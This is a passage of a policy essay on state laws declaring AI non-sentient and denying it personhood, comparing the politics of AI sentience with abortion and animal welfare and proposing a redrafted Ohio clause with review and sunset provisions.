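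Under California's AB 316, which Kalantry describes, a defendant sued over harm from AI cannot argue in defense that the AI acted autonomously. The law directly achieves what Claggett says he wants, and it applies equally whether or not the AI is conscious.

*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary of the Ohio bill, lists the declaration of non-sentience separately from the liability rules. Under those rules, the owner or user would be responsible for harm, developers could be liable for defects, and an AI system could not be held liable. All of these rules would still work if legislators deleted the declaration.

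Guilt in criminal cases often depends on intent, and a defendant might claim that the AI formed the intent by itself. A legislature can rule out that defense directly, as Camuel proposes to do in Kentucky, and then prosecutors never have to argue about what the AI experienced. A defender of the clause could argue that it helps in such cases, but the direct rule already solves the problem.

AI companies' defenses in court have little to do with sentience. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI responded when a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. A federal judge accepted neither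 argument in May 2025. OpenAI also relied on the First Amendment in a similar case. Stanger and Schneier think rights belong only to human beings, but a law denying rights to chatbots would not have defeated these arguments, because the companies were not claiming rights for the chatbots.

A more useful question for legislators is whether software counts as a product. TechNet, a trade group that includes leading AI companies, told Ohio's committee that product liability law already covers defective design. Scott said these laws generally don't apply to software because it isn't a physical object. If he is right, injured people may have fewer options than TechNet suggests, and only a rule on products would help them.

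Missouri's SB 1012 contained such a rule, which the trade association NetChoice opposed. In NetChoice's testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) called the classification of AI as a product "fatal to the bill". She objected that companies would be liable for behavior they could not predict, and that anyone who substantially modified a system would count as its developer. She did not object to the declaration that AI is non-sentient. Companies have little reason to oppose that declaration, because it places no burden on them and might protect them from future duties toward their own systems.

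Some of NetChoice's objections are reasonable. A company that fixes a security flaw in someone else's system shouldn't become responsible for everything the system later does. Bos made a weaker argument that companies would have less reason to invest in safety because they could not use ethical training as a defense. Under the Ohio bill and SB 1474, a label such as "ethically trained" does not excuse harm by itself, but a company could still present evidence of the precautions it took.

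Putting sentience and responsibility in the same title can also hide what a bill does about responsibility. The version that Missouri's House committee approved would have spared negligent developers punitive damages if they had followed certain standards. Missouri's SB 1474 would let courts hold a parent company liable if, for instance, it had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay for damage. Ohio's bill lists the same grounds but weakens this safeguard by presuming that the parent company is not liable unless the injured person proves otherwise. All these bills declare AI non-sentient, but they would give victims quite different chances of being compensated.

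Even as a statement about moral status, the clause might not give its sponsors the grounds they want for denying AI personhood. *Artificial Persons* argues that sentience may not be the only basis for personhood. It gives comparable importance to what philosophers call the two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a view of the good life. Someone who accepted that argument could agree with Claggett that an AI system feels nothing and still think it might deserve personhood.

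### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, and an individual, Joel Ban, sued Utah over its law on January 30, 2025. This is the only reported lawsuit against one of these laws. The group called the law an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions".

In its complaint, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) defines a legal person as anything that has at least one legal right. Under that definition, Utah has forbidden its courts to recognize any right in an animal or an AI system. The group argues that this takes over the work of judges, who develop the common law case by case, and so violates the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. It also relies on a clause that keeps the courts open to people seeking a remedy.

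On March 21, Utah asked the court to dismiss the case. The State of Utah (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, that the dispute was a political question for the other branches of government, and that the constitutional claims failed anyway. The Nonhuman Rights Project replied on April 4 that it did have standing and was not asking the court to decide whether any animal has rights.

That last point makes the lawsuit more modest, but it may also make standing harder to prove, since the group does not point to a particular animal whose claim the law has blocked. On the merits, Utah can answer that legislatures often change judge-made rules, so the group has to show that forbidding courts to recognize a whole class of rights is different.

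The case was still pending in mid-2026, according to Rost. If the group wins its separation-of-powers argument, Utah's judges will be free to consider whether an AI system could be a person, but the ruling would not require them to conclude that it could.

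## Whether AI sentience will divide politics as abortion did

Legislators from both parties have voted for bills that deny AI personhood, and almost nobody has organized against them. Several researchers nevertheless expect AI sentience to become a deeply divisive political issue, and some compare it with abortion. They could still be right despite the current agreement, because abortion did not divide the parties at first either.

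### How abortion became partisan

When the Supreme Court decided *Roe* in 1973, neither party was identified with either side of the abortion issue. *Abortion*, by the political scientist Adams (1997), traces how that changed, using 176 House and Senate votes from 1973 to 1994. For each year, he calculated the share of each party's votes that supported abortion rights.

Until 1979, Republicans in the Senate split over abortion in about the same proportion as Democrats in the House. Then Senate Republicans moved against abortion rights, while Democrats in both chambers moved toward them. By 1994, more than 80 percent of Democrats voted for abortion rights and a similar share of Republicans voted against them, a gap of 65 percentage points between the parties.

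Most members of Congress voted the same way on abortion more than 90 percent of the time throughout their careers, and Adams found at most a couple who seemed to have switched sides. The parties changed mainly because new members replaced old ones. If opposing abortion made a Republican candidate even very slightly more likely to win, and a Democrat slightly less likely, the effect would build up over successive elections, because voters fill nearly 470 seats in Congress every two years. Adams also cites interviews with Republican officials and pollsters showing that anti-abortion groups had worked in Republican primaries against Senate candidates who supported abortion rights.

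Voters divided by party over abortion later than Congress did. Adams used national surveys of about 30,000 people, which asked in most years whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances, such as rape or poverty. Overall opinion barely changed in two decades, but Democratic voters came to favor abortion rights more than Republican voters did. Until the late 1980s, Republican voters had favored them slightly more, even though Republicans in Congress were voting against them.

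The table shows the percentage of each group who called themselves Democrats minus the percentage who called themselves Republicans. A negative number means more people called themselves Republicans.

| View of abortion | 1972 | 1984 | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in fewer than three of the six circumstances | 35 | 17 | −3 | −18 |
| Legal in three to five | 29 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Legal in all six | 14 | 9 | 17 | 16 |

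Almost all the change relative to the other groups came from people who opposed abortion. Democrats kept their lead among abortion's firmest supporters but lost 53 points among its opponents.

Adams concluded that politicians moved first and voters followed. Democrats in Congress became more supportive of abortion rights, when following their own voters would have made them less supportive. This is a good argument, but his data could not prove the conclusion, because he had only about 20 yearly observations and no survey had followed the same people long enough to show whether they changed parties because of abortion.

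*Before Reagan* (O'Brian 2019) gives ordinary voters a larger role in the parties' split over abortion. By 1970, people who opposed abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, the Vietnam War and feminism. Racial conservatives and supporters of a strong military joined the Republican coalition before abortion became a major issue, which gave Republican politicians a reason to oppose abortion once it did. White evangelical churchgoers also favored restrictions on abortion before their leaders joined the anti-abortion movement.

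O'Brian finds that by 1972, opponents of abortion were more likely to vote Republican for president. Adams's figures for that year show only a slight difference, with opponents favoring Nixon by 19 points and the firmest supporters favoring him by 17. In 1976, opponents favored the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, by 23 points and the firmest supporters favored him by only 9, so the alignment was far from fixed in the 1970s. Both accounts can be right if voters' other opinions made one alignment easier than the reverse, and politicians and activists then brought about the easier one.

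### Why AI sentience might follow

Adams was testing a theory that only a few issues can reshape the parties. Such an issue has to last for years, cut across existing party lines and be simple enough for people to form an opinion without expert knowledge. Whether a machine can feel might qualify, because anyone who has talked to a chatbot can have a view on it, even though the science is difficult.

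According to Hohmann in *Sentient AI*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch fears that people will split into two camps, one that sees future AI as sentient and one that sees it as unfeeling. The Undark opinion essay *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) predicts that the camps will follow ideological lines and will form even if AI only appears conscious.

Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about AI's moral status, gives the most detailed forecast in *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* He expects many people to form strong bonds with AI companions, some of which may ask for protection themselves. Companies would resist rights that reduced their profits, and could lose enormous sums if AI workers owned themselves. People worried about safety might fear that AI systems with more rights would escape human control. He considers the possibility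 that Democrats will support AI rights and Republicans will oppose them.

Caviola's later chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, adds that a system's humanlike behavior may be a poor guide to what happens inside it. A user who feels sure that an AI companion is suffering could then disagree with experts who see no sign of suffering in its design.

More research may not settle the dispute over AI sentience. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that someone must interpret the result of any test for consciousness, so people will always be able to contest the conclusion. They also regard the current concern about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger argument over whether to protect AI. Similarly, measurements of stress hormones could not settle the dispute over fetal pain, and campaigners already knew which laws they wanted.

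Campaigners can also find experts on AI who agree with them. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola describes a survey in which experts put the chance that people will create digital minds at 73 percent, though experts who agree to forecast digital minds may be those who already take the idea seriously. In a broader survey of philosophers that his essay cites, 39 percent thought future AI could be conscious and 27 percent thought it implausible. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. These findings are compatible because the surveys concern future systems and Hoel and Aguirre's claim concerns current ones, but a legislator who hears only one of them could be badly misled.

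The question also involves beliefs about what a human being is. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, traces the American idea of natural rights to beliefs about humans as created beings. Fasel's *Robot Rights without Human Frights* discusses the fear that giving AI rights would blur the line between humans and machines and weaken everyone's rights. Fasel supports a form of robot rights but considers the fear justified, particularly if those rights depend on an individual robot's abilities.

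These beliefs could extend the abortion divide to AI. In her 2010 column on Nebraska's act, Colb called the belief that a fertilized egg matters because it is human "inherently hostile to animal rights", since it gives no weight to the capacity to suffer. The belief counts against AI rights for the same reason. Many religious conservatives therefore already hold a principle that gives an embryo full status and a machine none. If O'Brian is right about abortion, Republican politicians would have an incentive to adopt that principle once voters cared about AI sentience.

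Early laws may encourage a partisan divide by associating one party with one side of the issue. Most sponsors of the AI bills are Republicans, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that many of the bills share nearly identical text, with ample evidence of coordination across states. A Democrat who later proposed a modest protection for AI systems would first have to repeal a law that Republicans had written.

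Companies can provoke the dispute too. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic banned its customers from abusing its models. Within weeks, Daniel McCarthy of the conservative Intercollegiate Studies Institute wrote in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (The Patriot Post, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders were attacking human dignity and that the ban was part of a campaign to make people treat AI as conscious.

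### Why it might not

Abortion laws affect the bodies and lives of a very large number of people, many of whom know someone who has needed an abortion. This gives both sides a reason to keep fighting. A law protecting AI would not affect anyone's pregnancy. It would mostly cost companies money and make products less convenient for users. Those interests can be powerful, but people compromise more easily over money than over whether a woman must give birth.

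The politics of AI personhood also lack an opposing side. In the 1970s, each party contained many supporters and many opponents of abortion rights. The parties could sort because voters and politicians on both sides could move. So far, the politicians who have voted on AI personhood overwhelmingly agree, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found virtually no organized opposition to the bills.

What the laws take away helps explain this. A fetal pain ban immediately stopped some women from having abortions, and doctors could sue, but a law saying that AI is not a person takes nothing from anyone today, because no AI system has rights to lose. Opposition might grow if a law affected people who care about particular systems. For example, Wisconsin's failed bill would have barred AI from marrying, which someone attached to an AI companion might take personally.

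Public opinion is less one-sided than the votes. Caviola cites a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute in which 38 percent of Americans favored some legal rights for AI and more than half opposed them. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and the rest were unsure. The institute is not neutral. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) lists it among the groups that have promoted AI personhood. Still, a politician who took up AI rights would probably find some support. The figures don't show how strongly people hold these views, and an opinion about a hypothetical right is probably much easier to change than one about abortion.

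Companies can also train a chatbot to describe feelings or to deny having any, whereas nobody designs a fetus to look as if it is in pain. In his chapter, Caviola recommends designing systems to reduce confusion about their moral status. If the large companies all did so, many users might never think their chatbot was suffering. But Caviola expects some customers to want a partner or friend with real feelings, and companies that sell AI companions could profit by persuading them that they have one.

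### The animal precedent

People may also respond to AI as they have to animals, with little political conflict. Caviola, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo make this comparison in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, which Krawczyk reviews in *Weekly Psych Update*. They draw on how people perceive consciousness in animals to identify psychological, social and economic influences on how people will perceive it in AI.

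Agreeing that a being can feel has not led most people to protect it much. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, doubts that animal consciousness was ever very controversial outside science, since people don't seriously question whether their dogs, fish or even tarantulas are sentient. Yet most people still eat animals, and Caviola notes that the animal rights movement is still fairly small. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, quoted in Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?*, similarly predicts that if a language model patiently explained why it believed it was sentient, people would go on using it "without so much as a hiccup."

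People find it harder to recognize claims that would disrupt their lives. The animal advocate Leenaert argues that people can think more clearly about beings they do not use, and can more easily protect them by law. When the Nonhuman Rights Project tried to free an elephant named Happy from a New York zoo, one important argument against freeing her was that society could not cope with the consequences of making such an animal a legal person. A court could say the same about a chatbot, because people already depend on AI for much of their work.

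Caviola thinks people may come to treat AI systems as unequally as they treat animals. They might insist that their AI companions be happy, as they do with pets, while ignoring systems that work out of sight, as they ignore animals on factory farms. A company could satisfy its customers by making the companions seem content. This might be terrible for sentient AI, but it would cause little political conflict.

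| | Abortion | Animal protection | AI sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree that the being can feel? | No, for much of pregnancy | Mostly, for familiar animals | No |
| Who would bear the main cost of protecting it? | Pregnant women | Farmers, researchers and consumers | Companies and users |
| Who campaigns for it? | Large, well-organized groups | Smaller groups | A few small groups so far |
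| What did the early laws do? | Restricted abortion | Regulated how people treat and kill animals | Denied personhood |

The comparison with animals is limited because an AI system, unlike a pig, can argue for its own freedom in the user's language. Caviola thinks people's convictions about AI might become stronger than their convictions about animals or abortion, because a companion they talk to every day is less abstract to them. This is plausible for people who have such companions, but much less so for people who use AI only for tasks such as writing invoices.

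People also disagree about whether AI can suffer, as they do about a fetus at 22 weeks. Most of the argument over farming, by contrast, is about what humans owe to animals, such as pigs, that everyone accepts can suffer. AI sentience therefore resembles fetal pain as a scientific dispute, but so far it resembles animal protection in who would pay for reform and how few people are demanding it.

### What the votes and polls show so far

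The House votes on AI personhood in Oklahoma and Tennessee were so lopsided that the parties cannot have been on opposite sides, and a Democratic legislator is proposing a similar law in Kentucky.

These votes are weak evidence about the future. Nebraska's fetal pain act also passed easily, even though the parties in Congress had been far apart on abortion for two decades. Three years later a similar ban passed the U.S. House by a much narrower margin. A wide margin in one state may reflect local opinion, or legislators' reluctance to vote against a popular bill. The votes may also have come too early to show a partisan divide. Adams found only five recorded votes on abortion in Congress from 1973 to 1975, and they would not have predicted how far apart the parties later moved.

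Agreement on accountability can also look like agreement on sentience. A legislator who believes that AI might be conscious could still support the Kentucky proposal for the sake of criminal responsibility. The same legislator could support a New Jersey bill that would make chatbot companies liable as sellers of a product, even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill follows a model written by consumer groups that treats chatbots as products, not people.

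Polls on AI in general show little division by party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October survey in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party was better at handling the issue. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill.

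The evidence from the states is more mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, about the same as the year before. The share with primary sponsors from both parties was 7 percent, down from 11. Lawmakers in both parties increasingly work on the same topics, but mostly in separate bills. None of these figures measures opinion about sentience, and people who agree that AI is moving too fast could still disagree about whether it can suffer.

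It isn't clear which party would take which side. In Caviola's example, Democrats favor AI rights, perhaps because they might extend their concern for vulnerable groups to AI. But Javier Milei, Argentina's free-market president, is one of the most prominent politicians to favor a form of legal status for AI. According to Brakel, he has proposed "non-human corporations". If AI rights came to look like a favor to technology companies, many Democrats would have good reason to oppose them. The turn toward protecting AI already has critics who don't fit easily into the abortion divide. They include Naaman and Pasquale, academics worried about the politics of AI consciousness, and McCarthy, a conservative columnist.

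On this evidence, a conflict on the scale of abortion seems unlikely in the next few years, and widespread indifference seems more likely. Such a conflict becomes more likely if large numbers of people grow attached to AI companions and a law then restricts those relationships. The parties could still divide over the issue without mass conflict, because the party divide on abortion began with politicians and activists while most voters kept their existing opinions.

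People who disagree about AI sentience can still agree on policy. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) argue that continued public discussion could help people find policies they all accept for different reasons, or compromises that give each side something. They work for Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the dispute's outcome, but the idea is sound. For example, people who believe in AI sentience and people who don't can both support a rule that companies must pay for the harm their systems cause. Bales and Gabriel concede that such discussion is slow and hard to sustain.

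### Signs that sorting has begun

The clearest sign of such a divide would be a growing gap between the parties in recorded votes. Adams measured this gap by subtracting the share of one party's members who vote for a bill from the share of the other's. Many of the AI bills use the same wording, so a vote in Ohio can be compared with one in Missouri. Votes on non-sentience clauses would be more informative than votes on whole bills, which members may support because of the liability rules. A gap that widened over several sessions would be stronger evidence than a single party-line vote, which could reflect local politics.

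Party platforms may change at about the same time. A promise to regulate AI would do little to distinguish the parties, since both could make it. A plank stating that only human beings can be persons, or that the state should investigate AI suffering, would commit candidates to a position on the disputed question. If campaign groups also start to spend money in primary elections against candidates of their own party over those candidates' views on AI personhood, the slow replacement that Adams described could follow, even if no sitting legislator changes sides.

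A warning sign among experts would be rival organizations whose conclusions can be predicted from which party invites them to testify. Disagreement alone is not a warning sign, because scientists should disagree about an unsettled question. In the abortion debate, legislators who wanted testimony that a fetus feels pain could call on the Lozier Institute, and those who wanted the opposite could call on ACOG. AI has advocacy groups on both sides of the personhood question, but no established pair of opposing scientific bodies.

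Surveys could detect the conditions for partisan sorting before it happens. O'Brian found that views on abortion were already correlated with views on civil rights and war before the parties took different positions. A useful survey would therefore ask the same people about AI sentience, religion, abortion, animals and technology companies, and repeat the questions every year. Party loyalty is likely to change late. Opponents of abortion still leaned Democratic in 1984, five years after the parties in Congress had begun to separate.

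## Writing a sentience law that can be corrected

Any legislature can repeal a mistaken finding by an ordinary vote, but Nebraska's legislators left theirs unchanged for at least nine years because nothing required them to review it. Legislators who have to act before scientists agree can leave the disputed claim out of the law. They can also set a date for reviewing the question, name an event that triggers a review, or assign a committee to reopen it.

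### Saying nothing about sentience

The simplest course is to regulate what people do and leave sentience out, so that the law contains no scientific claim that could go out of date. California did this when it barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. Rules about how a being is treated can also leave sentience out. British law on veterinary medicines covers bees, and the zoo licensing law covers insects, although Parliament has not recognized either as sentient.

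However, leaving sentience out of a law works better for liability than for welfare. A company can see why it should pay for harm to a customer, but it will ask why it must spend money on how it treats its own software. Tim Bonner of the Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for field sports and rural interests, told British MPs that it is hard to see why anyone would protect the welfare of an animal that isn't sentient (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). If an AI system were sentient, a law that didn't mention sentience would not require anyone to notice.

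### Sunset clauses and triggers

Under a sunset clause, a law lapses unless legislators pass it again. In The Regulatory Review, Rost suggests a ten-year sunset for Oklahoma's ban on AI personhood. The ban would take full effect at once, but a later legislature would have to reconsider it.

The expiration date has no connection to the science, so legislators might take eight years to respond to a discovery made in the second year of a ten-year law. They may also renew the law out of habit, or let it lapse because they are deadlocked. Congress did both with surveillance powers under the PATRIOT Act, extending them several times before some lapsed in 2020.

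If a personhood ban expired, little would change at first because no court has granted AI personhood, but the end of a liability rule could leave injured people with no claim. A drafter should therefore attach the sunset only to the provision that new evidence might undermine. Even then, a sunset is a poor remedy for a false declaration, because the declaration would stay in force for the full ten years.

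At minimum, Rost proposes requiring the legislature to review its ban if a body such as the National Academies reports that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states has materially changed. This ties the review to evidence, but the Academies might never write such a report unless somebody paid for it, and people could dispute what counts as "materially changed." The choice of body would also be contentious. For a fetal pain law, one side would have wanted ACOG and the other the Lozier Institute. The report might also leave the main question open, as the National Academy of Sciences did in 1981 on the personhood of embryos.

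Rost's trigger would only start a review. If it ended the ban automatically, an outside body could change state law, and opponents could challenge that as an improper transfer of legislative power.

### Which animals the UK Act covers

Rost also praises Britain for creating a standing committee "rather than legislating which species qualify." This is a common simplification, and it is wrong. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) lists the animals it covers:

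- all vertebrates except humans
- cephalopod mollusks, such as octopuses and squid
- decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimp

Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Animal Sentience Committee doesn't make that decision, and it describes its work as being about welfare, not the definition of sentience.

Parliament also took a position on the science. According to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) from Defra, the department responsible for animal welfare, the phrase "animals as sentient beings" recognizes that the listed animals are sentient. Ministers can add invertebrates to the list, but removing any animal would require a new act. They couldn't use this power to add an AI system, because it is not an invertebrate.

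The bill covered only vertebrates when the government introduced it in May 2021. The review by Birch's team, which Defra had commissioned in 2020, appeared on November 19, 2021, after other scientists had checked it. The House of Lords added cephalopods and decapods to the bill on December 6. In Nebraska, by contrast, the sponsor wrote the findings before the committee heard any experts.

Birch had told MPs that July that the evidence of sentience was very strong for octopuses but thin for the farmed shrimp sold as king prawns. He favored including the shrimp anyway, because he didn't want to exempt animals merely because few people had studied them. The law had never required separate proof for each species of vertebrate. He also advised against writing the scientific criteria for sentience into the act. The criteria officials used in 1993, when Britain changed its law on animal experiments,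 were already out of date, and he expected today's to be out of date in 10 or 20 years.

### What the committee can do

The committee can examine any UK government policy, finished or still in preparation. It reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animals' welfare, and it can recommend changes. Its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

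A minister must then give Parliament a written response within three months, not counting long recesses. The minister doesn't have to accept any recommendation or put animals before other concerns. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Animals as sentient beings* points out that the act doesn't directly require the government to consider sentience, so nobody can go to court to make it do so.

By April 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee had published ten reports, on subjects ranging from dangerous dogs to online safety, and its website listed six government responses. Its report on the XL Bully ban was among the most critical. Officials had estimated that there were 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners registered more than 50,000, so many more dogs than expected faced muzzles, seizure or long stays in kennels. The committee found an "evidence void at the heart of this legislation" and asked for better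 data on dog attacks (Animal Sentience Committee, 2025).

The UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) conceded that the evidence had been limited, but ministers kept the ban and said they would consider a task force's advice on data. Two later replies were similar. When the committee recommended a UK-wide ban on selling glue traps, *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) recognized the merit of the idea and said "it is being considered." On lead ammunition, *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026) mostly "noted" the committee's concerns, though it explained why it thought a three-year transition was long enough.

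These replies committed ministers to very little, but ministers did have to give reasons in public and, in the case of the dogs, admit a weakness in the evidence. Nobody in Nebraska had to do that for the findings on fetal pain. In January 2026 an MP asked how effective Defra's engagement with the reports had been. The minister replied that the department responds as the law requires and considers recommendations "as appropriate," but she named no policy that had changed (Eagle, 2026, *Animal Sentience Committee*).

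### Critics from both sides

Before the Animal Sentience Committee's first members took office, Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, warned that ministers might often disregard the committee, as they had disregarded the government's expert council on illegal drugs, but he also thought it might become an important new check on them. A-LAW's *Animal sentience*, written by lawyers who work for animal welfare, argued that the committee needed more independence, power and resources. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch* called for at least 15 to 20 members. The minister appoints all the members, and the committee's website lists six.

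Field sports campaigners had the opposite worry. The Countryside Alliance's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2022) called the proposal a "skeleton Bill" because the committee's powers were unclear. Bonner feared that ministers would become too cautious, and that opponents of a policy would use critical reports to challenge it in court. The committee has not always sided with campaigners against hunting, though. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reports that the committee found Defra had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on deer and gray squirrels, but asked for a review of shooters' competence.

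The most serious criticism is that recognition has brought crabs and octopuses little protection. In a letter for the committee, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) point out that the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, covers neither group. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, so a researcher can perform a painful procedure on a crab without a license. Ministers didn't have to reply to the letter because it wasn't a formal report. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate advisory group, still lists a review of crab and lobster welfare among its later projects, five years after Birch's team reported.

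The act also has no procedure for deciding when evidence is strong enough to add another animal. Veit (2026) published an open letter in *Breaking News* in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers to create one, with farmed insects particularly in mind. Parliament gave ministers the power to update the list but set no deadline for using it. A legislature that copies the act should add a fixed date for reviewing the list.

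### Birch's proposal: precautions chosen by citizens

Birch separates the question of which beings might be sentient from the question of what to do about it. Scientists can advise on the first, using his idea of a sentience candidate. The second involves trade-offs and values, so he wants panels of ordinary citizens to hear evidence and help weigh the options.

The panels would look for proportionate precautions. As he explained to MPs, a proportionate measure does enough to reduce the risk to welfare, creates no new risk as bad as the old one and imposes no needless burdens. A lobster boiled alive takes two or three minutes to die, while a trained chef can kill one with a knife in 10 to 15 seconds, so a ban on live boiling is easy to justify. Rules for fishing boats would have to be ones a crew could follow at sea. A panel might accept a rule that companies keep a copy of any AI system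 they retire, but reject one that forbade them to retire systems at all.

This approach doesn't require settling whether lobsters or AI systems are sentient. It also avoids treating a realistic possibility of sentience as grounds for a right to life, the step Gibson took in arguing from lobsters to fetuses.

One objection is that interested groups could capture a panel. Choosing members by lot makes them hard to bribe, but whoever writes the question and picks the expert witnesses can still steer them, as the Senate subcommittee did in 1981. AI companies would have an unusual advantage because they hold most of the information about how their systems work. Expert committees face the same suspicion. Penny Hawkins, who now sits on the Animal Sentience Committee, spoke for the bill in 2021 on behalf of the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. She told MPs that she had served on a committee on animal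 experiments with an employee of the campaign group PETA, that both sat as individuals, and that the experiments continued. Publishing every submission and letting each side name some witnesses would reduce the risk for both panels and expert committees.

The other objection is that politicians can ignore a panel, and the British record supports it. Birch admitted that a compulsory response was "not very much in the way of teeth." He added that there are limits to how much power anyone should want to give experts, and the same is true of 50 unelected citizens. A legislature could go a little further by requiring a recorded vote on each recommendation, which would let members reject it but show voters how each member voted.

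### The comparison with gun research

Rost uses the history of gun research to argue that a declaration about AI could do harm even if nobody enforced it. The Dickey Amendment of 1996 stopped the CDC from promoting gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then collapsed, and Rost says the shortage lasted 24 years. He thinks oversight bodies might likewise treat the question of AI's inner states as settled.

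He concedes that the mechanism differs, and the difference is large. The CDC depended on Congress for its budget, so its managers had good reason to avoid a subject that had angered Congress. Most researchers who study AI consciousness don't depend on the Ohio legislature for money. The comparison is more plausible for those who do, such as staff at a state agency or a public university. They might hesitate to study a question that the legislature claims to have answered. A drafter can address that worry by adding one sentence to the law.

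### Ohio's clause, redrafted

Section 1357.02 of Ohio's pending House Bill 469 contains both the declaration of non-sentience and the ban on personhood. A replacement could read:

> (A) An AI system is not a person under the laws of this state.
>
> (B) Developers, manufacturers, owners and users are liable for harm as this chapter provides. It is not a defense that the harm arose from an AI system's autonomous behavior or emergent properties.
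>
> (C) This section is not a finding about whether any AI system is or could become sentient, and it does not restrict research on that question.
>
> (D) By December 31, 2031, a joint committee shall hold public hearings on division (A), publish the evidence it receives and recommend whether to keep, amend or repeal that division.
>
> (E) Division (A) expires on December 31, 2036, unless the General Assembly reenacts it. The rest of this chapter does not expire.

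Division (B) uses the bill's definition of "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that nobody specifically programmed. Strohacker notes that the bill itself defines the term but never uses it. An injured person would still have to prove a defect or negligence to win against a developer, so companies would not automatically pay for every harm such behaviors cause.

The bill has separate liability rules for owners and developers, but the Ohio General Assembly text defines "owner" to include anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a developer might also count as an owner. The drafters should say whether they intend that. The bill's general definition of "person" also excludes AI, and that exclusion would have to expire along with division (A).

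If division (A) expired, supporters who care mainly about accountability would lose nothing. The bans on AI marrying, owning property and running companies are in other sections and would stay. The rule that an AI system cannot bear liability would also stay, so a company still could not shift the blame onto its software.

Supporters with a religious purpose would lose the statement they wanted most. Claggett hoped to define what will "forever and always" be non-sentient, and the new clause leaves that open. The legislature could express his belief in a separate, nonbinding resolution, but he might reasonably consider that second best.

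They would also lose a barrier to future protections for AI. The original clause would stop officials and judges from treating AI as sentient under any state law. The new one excludes only personhood, and a law can protect a being without making it a person, as cruelty laws do for animals. A later legislature could repeal either clause, but under the original it would have to repeal a declaration that AI feels nothing before it could pass such protections.

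The expiry date would be their biggest concession, because they would have to win the vote again by 2036, perhaps against rich companies or voters who have grown attached to AI companions. They could keep the hearings and drop the expiry date, but a legislature could then skip the hearings without consequence, and the ban would continue even if no one had looked at the evidence.
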